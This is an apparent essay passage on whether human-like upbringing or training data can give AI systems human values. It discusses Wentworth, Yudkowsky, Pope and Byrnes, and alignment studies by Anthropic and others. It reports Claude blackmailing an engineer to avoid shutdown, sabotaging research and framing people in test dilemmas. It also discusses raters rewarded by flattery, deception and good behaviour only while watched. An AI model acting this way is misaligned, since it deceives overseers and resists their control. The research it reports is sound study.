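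A language model with more humanlike judgements might perform better only because it understands sentences better. To check whether the judgements themselves mattered, Wynn and colleagues gradually shifted each model's similarity judgements towards people's, and performance improved every time. The study is small, and all the ratings are averages from English-speaking internet users in the United States. More humanlike judgements didn't help models judge how difficult new actions are, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person.

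The agents also received human ratings directly, so they never had to infer anyone's goals from choices. Developers train chatbots in a broadly similar way, adjusting them towards answers that people rate highly. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) notes that this has much the same aim as inverse reinforcement learning but uses stated preferences instead of demonstrations. Wynn and colleagues also let nine language models, most of them chatbots, choose the actions themselves, and most of the nine averaged less than one immoral choice per run.

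### Alignment by default

That last result suggests that a language model can predict a good deal of what people approve of. In a 2020 essay, *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, asked whether this might be enough to make an AI pursue human values without any special effort. He thought it possible but unlikely:

1. Developers train a network to predict large amounts of data about the world, including people. To predict people well, it needs to model what they care about. Wentworth put the chance that such networks would represent human values in a simple, usable form at about 70%.
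2. Developers then train the network on examples or ratings of what people want. The easiest way to do well may be to use the model of human values that is already there. He gave this a 10% to 20% chance, provided the first step had worked.

Together these total 7% to 14%. His overall estimate at the time was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

The second step is less likely because ratings are an imperfect record of values. Suppose people rate 1,000 answers and misjudge 50 of them. If the mistakes are random, a network that goes by what people value will match 950 ratings, and no other rule can be expected to match more. But if raters consistently fall for flattery, a network that predicts their reactions could match all 1,000. Training would then favour pleasing the raters over doing what they value. Wentworth thought the ratings would have to be accurate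 enough to point to human values, yet noisy enough that the network couldn't learn how people produced them. He warned that there might be no such middle ground.

Developers could try many kinds of training and keep the systems that seem to behave well. Wentworth expected this to fail mainly through deception, though not necessarily intentional deception, because it favours systems that appear to people to behave well, whether or not they do.

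One reviewer of the essay thought 10% was much too high. The reviewer agreed that a network could learn what people mean by "human values", since people write about them constantly. But everyday talk about values is contradictory and full of showing off, and the reviewer didn't want to live with an AI that maximised "human values" as an average YouTube video uses the term. Developers would also need ways to detect when a concept stopped making sense in unfamiliar situations.

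Another reviewer liked the basic idea but thought Wentworth overstated its promise. A network that already understands people should need fewer examples to learn their values, but it will still need some, along with an assumption about how those examples relate to values. That assumption can be wrong, as it can in inverse reinforcement learning.

Wentworth later clarified that he was confident only that many kinds of learner would form concepts of the things human values are about, such as trees, cars and other people. He was much less sure that they would form concepts of values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. This makes the 70% for the first step harder to defend as a general claim, though a network trained on human writing might learn about values even if other kinds of learner wouldn't.

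Researchers could check the second step with a test modelled on those that separate shape from texture. They could collect answers that people rate highly at first but reject after checking them carefully, keep these out of the training data, and see whether the network's behaviour matches the first verdict or the later one. The test would be less reliable for a network that could also predict when people were going to check.

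## Would raising an AI like a child give it a child's values?

A machine could predict what people value without sharing those values. Similarly, an anthropologist may be able to predict exactly which foods a community will refuse and still eat them at home, because her own values guide what she eats.

For the argument from inputs to hold for values, a child's experience would therefore have to teach a machine what people care about and also make the machine care about those things. Knowing and caring usually develop together in children, so it's easy to assume that one upbringing produces both. The claim about knowledge is fairly plausible, since language models already predict a good deal of what people approve of, and most of the dispute is about whether the machine would care.

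### A lever from an alien ship

Turing wanted to educate a child machine mainly so that it would think. Others have proposed giving an AI kind but occasionally strict parents so that it would grow up kind. In his 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this proposal to a scene from an old science-fiction series in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. Their captain pries a lever off its bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it controlled.

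Yudkowsky thinks kind treatment works on children because evolution gave them machinery that responds to it, such as a tendency to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred. Every child has this machinery but upbringing varies, so people overlook the machinery and credit the upbringing.

He illustrates this with an animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather. The animal needs genes for the coat, a way of sensing cold, and a connection between the two, so it needs more inherited structure than an animal that always grows a thick coat. An observer might still think the cold alone produced the coat. By the same reasoning, an AI that became kind only when people treated it kindly would be harder to design than one that was kind regardless. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still want only that even if people raised it lovingly.

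Children also do more than copy what they hear. When the people around them speak a makeshift mix of languages without a consistent grammar, children develop a creole with a consistent grammar. Yudkowsky's other example, the Soviet Union's failure to raise selfless citizens, is weaker because the attempts may have been done badly.

The point about complexity applies better to specific responses than to general abilities. A program that multiplies any two numbers is shorter than one that multiplies every pair except 6 and 13. A general learner might likewise learn many responses to its surroundings without a separate mechanism for each. Yudkowsky also imagines programmers writing an AI's emotional responses line by line, whereas today's language models have learned many responses that nobody wrote. But even a general learner has a design, and Yudkowsky's main point is that this design determines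 how the environment affects it.

### "Don't steal" or "don't get caught"?

In a 2022 conversation with Yudkowsky, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a child whose parents punish him for stealing. The punishment could teach him "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing". Most children seem to learn the first lesson at least partly, and Alexander asked why an AI wouldn't.

He suggested one way a child might learn honesty without a special mechanism for it. A five-year-old tries never stealing, and also tries stealing only when he thinks his parents won't catch him. He is so bad at judging when they will catch him that the second rule fails, so he settles on never stealing. The habit sticks after he becomes clever enough to get away with it.

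Suppose a child gains 1 point from stealing a biscuit and loses 5 if he is punished. If his parents catch him half the time, stealing earns an average of 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5 points, so he does better by never stealing. If they caught him only a tenth of the time, he would average 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points and do better by stealing. On this account, the child learns honesty partly because he is bad at avoiding detection. A machine that was already good at it could receive the same punishments for the same offences and learn to steal when it is unlikely to be caught.

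Yudkowsky replied that a child's upbringing builds morality from parts that evolution supplied. As evidence, he cited the Wason selection task. Four cards each have a number on one side and a colour on the other, and people must choose which to turn over to check whether every even number has red on the back. Most get it wrong. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18, though the logic is the same. A common explanation is that people have an innate ability to detect cheats.

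Steven Byrnes, who researches how brain-like AI might work, thought people might do better just because the drinking rule makes sense to them. He expected them to do as well with a rule about keeping your hand off a hot stove, which involves no cheating. One reader of the conversation tested an OpenAI language model, which failed the standard version in all ten attempts but solved the stove version in nine out of ten. The model had no evolved cheat detector, although it had learned from text written by people who may have one.

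Alexander also asked whether a machine with a brain's size and structure would turn out the same given the same training data. Yudkowsky said no, because he took this to mean training an ordinary neural network on what a person sees. Several readers thought the answer had to be yes. If "structure" includes everything a newborn brain starts with, the machine and the child are the same learner. Both answers can be right, since they concern different machines. The practical question is how much of the newborn's structure engineers would have to copy.

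Yudkowsky roughly estimated how much genetic information wires the brain. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or 750 megabytes. If 90% of that is junk and 10% of the rest wires the brain, the wiring instructions take up 7.5 megabytes, about as much as ten long novels. Most of what an adult brain contains must therefore come from development and experience.

But a few megabytes can still contain very important instructions. Yudkowsky suggested that the brain already predicts other people partly by pretending to be them, so evolution needed only a small addition to make it feel some of what it imagines. That could be why people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's foot. Byrnes thinks the megabytes mostly contain learning rules, network layouts and a way of calculating rewards, which are the kinds of things AI engineers already write. Even if he's right,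 nobody knows how to write the instructions for empathy.

### Rewards inside the head

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that people learn their goals and preferences during their lives, largely by reinforcement learning. But the rewards come from inside the brain, so the child's brain determines whether a parent's praise is rewarding.

Suppose two children, Ana and Ben, each lose 1 point by giving up a toy and receive the same praise for it. Ana enjoys the praise, which is worth 2 points to her, so she gains 1 point overall and becomes more likely to share. Ben finds the praise embarrassing and loses another point, so he loses 2 points overall and becomes less likely to share.

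Parents are also at a disadvantage because they can't see what a child is thinking. Byrnes imagines a child who enjoys defiant thoughts. The child's brain might reward those thoughts 3,000 times a day, each time at exactly the right moment. The parents, meanwhile, praise the child a few times a day, sometimes after misbehavior they don't know about.

Unlike parents, programmers can write the reward function, the rule that calculates an AI's rewards. If they only imitated what parents do, they would leave out this function, which parenting depends on. But if programmers, like parents, can't tell what their learner is thinking, rewarding good behaviour may also reward a plan to behave well only while someone is watching.

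Byrnes also doubts that childhood lessons usually last. Accents and some phobias do, but people keep learning as they move, change jobs and make new friends, and they tend to settle into whatever their own brains find rewarding. An AI that kept learning after a careful upbringing might similarly drift towards whatever it was later rewarded for.

### What twin and adoption studies show

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twin grow up in equally similar conditions, a simple calculation separates the influences on a trait:

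heritability ≈ 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

shared environment ≈ 2 × fraternal correlation − identical correlation

If identical twins correlate at 0.50 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.25, heritability is 50% and the effect of their shared home is zero. The other 50% of the variation comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error. Adoption studies approach the same question by comparing adopted children with their adoptive and biological families.

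Byrnes summarises the findings as showing that adult personality depends substantially on genes and very little on parenting, at least within the ordinary range of homes. Abuse and neglect are exceptions. Parenting can affect how children behave while they are young, but these effects tend to fade. This is evidence against the idea that parents can shape a child at will.

Gamma and Liebrenz point out in *Rethinking heritability* that behavioural geneticists use "heritability" in a technical sense, for the share of a trait's variation in a population that is associated with genetic variation. High heritability therefore isn't evidence that children could do without an upbringing. If every child in a study hears English at home, the study can't detect the effect of hearing English, because that exposure doesn't vary. Yet no child would speak English without hearing it. The same could be true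 of values that nearly all parents teach.

High heritability does not rule out learning either. A person who inherits a small, weak body may learn to be cautious because fights are more dangerous for her, and a twin study would count her caution as partly genetic. Byrnes thinks people inherit different internal rewards and then learn different preferences from them. That may help explain why the heritability of many behavioural traits rises with age, since adults have more freedom than children to find situations that suit them.

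These studies compare human twins, whose genes differ only slightly. A machine lacks nearly everything the twins have in common, so the studies can't show what would happen if someone raised a machine in the same homes.

### The case that training data can shape values

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, made the opposing case in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky. He argued that human values form through fairly general learning, much like that of today's neural networks. The architecture behind language models can learn to process images and sound with few changes. When a person loses a sense, the brain region that served it can take on other work. Pope therefore expects a learner's data to heavily shape what it becomes, and language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

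Pope also thinks evolution is a misleading guide to AI. Yudkowsky often points out that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people use contraception and eat ice cream. Pope replies that evolution could only adjust the genes that set up learning, which he compares to an AI's training code. It couldn't directly adjust the connections that store what a person has learned, the way training adjusts the numbers in a neural network. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have made them care about it, whereas a network trained on human writing does encounter the concept of human values.

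On this view, people like ice cream simply because they ate some, it activated their reward circuits, and they wanted more. The lesson for developers would be to avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. Pope doesn't think this is easy, because developers often use learned reward functions and don't know exactly what these reward.

The ice cream example supports Byrnes as much as it supports Pope, because the circuits that respond to sugar and fat were there before the ice cream. A child without them could eat the same dessert and not learn to want it. Evidence that brains and networks can learn many skills by general methods doesn't show that they would learn to want the same things. And developers can withhold rewards only for the bad actions they detect, so an AI could learn to avoid getting caught, as the boy did.

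Pope's better argument is that an AI doesn't need to repeat a human childhood. Developers can choose far more of its training data than parents can of a child's experience, and they can also adjust the network directly. If so, training might give an AI good values even though giving it a child's inputs would not.

### Predicting people and being one

Yudkowsky argues that training on human writing needn't make a model think like a person, because the model's task is to predict what people write, which is harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its prime factors. The page's author can choose 83 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,051. A model that reads "8,051" has to find the two primes to predict what comes next. If the primes are large enough, no known practical method could find them fast enough.

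A model also has to predict the mistakes that a particular person makes without trying. Yudkowsky concludes that this prediction task has no ceiling at human intelligence, and that it would be surprising if training on it produced a mind that worked like ours.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, accepts that perfect prediction has no such ceiling, but denies that this makes the task different in kind from the one humans face. Brains also try to predict what their senses will receive, and perfect prediction would have no ceiling for them either. A physicist looking for a new particle, for example, has to predict the outcomes of vast numbers of collisions.

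Kulveit also argues that we can't tell what a learner with limited resources will do from how hard the task is to do perfectly. The easiest way to predict a person's regular mistakes may be to copy the process that causes them, while random mistakes may not be worth predicting. A model may therefore think like a person in some respects and very differently in others. Another participant in the discussion illustrated the difference between perfect and actual performance with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the time by guessing.

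Kulveit's reply is persuasive about how a model might think, but it doesn't settle what the model would care about. Human writing comes from kind people, cruel people and liars, and a good predictor has to be able to continue text by any of them. Even if it did so by copying human thought, something else would have to determine whose values guided its own actions.

### Teaching a model the reasons

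Developers therefore train models further after the models have learned from text. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested how far such training carries over to new situations in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The researchers suspected that in unfamiliar situations Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in fiction. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A person's honesty doesn't usually depend on what others call her, so this suggests that the earlier training had attached good behaviour partly to a character.

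Researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different examples, then measured how often each version chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | 29 million | about 3% |
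| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI behaved well in every example of the test-like dilemmas, with or without the extra reasoning. Most of the difference came from explaining why it behaved well. To get these explanations, the researchers gave the model that wrote the examples extra instructions about honesty and respect for rules, then removed the instructions before training.

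The advice examples are more informative about values because they were much less like the test. In the test, the AI faced a dilemma itself and could act on it, whereas in the examples it only advised a person who faced one. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit of its behaviour, while training on dilemmas like the test had not reduced bad behaviour on separate audits.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

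Other experiments trained the models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. Many of the stories showed a character setting boundaries or handling self-criticism in ordinary difficult conversations. None was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures cover blackmail alone, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. The benefit of training on the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

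These results are good evidence for Pope's claim that data can shape what an AI does in new situations. They provide much less support for raising an AI like a child. The extra training used thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs, which no child grows up with. The models had also already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so the extra training may have drawn out a character they could already portray.

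It's also hard to tell whether the models came to care about the constitution or only learned what it requires. Those that remembered its contents better tended to blackmail less, so they had done more than memorise it. But the models gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks and when they asked "What do you think?" This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic released. Kutasov and colleagues took the gap as a sign that the model did not fully identify with the Claude character.

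They also acknowledge that good scores on a limited set of tests can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere, and that they don't know which features of the stories helped. All the models came from one company, which also designed the tests.

### When does the training carry over?

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report another success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents developed training methods against ten measurable failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

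Yet *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, because Kutasov and colleagues were describing the methods that had worked best, and one of their main findings was that training on dilemmas similar to those in the test generalized poorly.

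Lindsey also reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That makes it harder to check whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that guide it.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues tried to predict how training a model on one value would affect other values. They used four openly available models and 66 values from Claude's constitution. For 49 of the values, they trained a separate copy of each model on 4,000 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair fitted the value better. They also trained copies on written examples of a single value. They tested every copy on up to 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflicted.

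Their score measures how much of the available room for change the training used:

- If support for a value rises from *a* to *b*, the score is (b − a) / (1 − a).
- If it falls from *a* to *b*, the score is (b − a) / a.

Suppose a model favours honesty in 60% of the relevant scenarios. If training it to be considerate raises this to 80%, the score is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. If the training lowers it to 30%, the score is −0.3 / 0.6 = −0.5.

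Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05. The best methods used the model's internal activity as it processed examples of each value, and reached 0.45. No measure of similarity could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect another more than the reverse. The internal activity therefore helped predict the effects but left most of the pattern unexplained.

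Every scenario forced a choice between two values, so some of the apparent harm to other values may come from the test's design. But Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

They also trained 64 copies of one model on random sets of six values. They then inserted an answer that violated those values into a conversation, as if the model had given it, and checked whether the model returned to its values or continued in the same way as the inserted answer. Models tended to hold to their values better when the six were more alike in internal activity, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not reliably predict this either.
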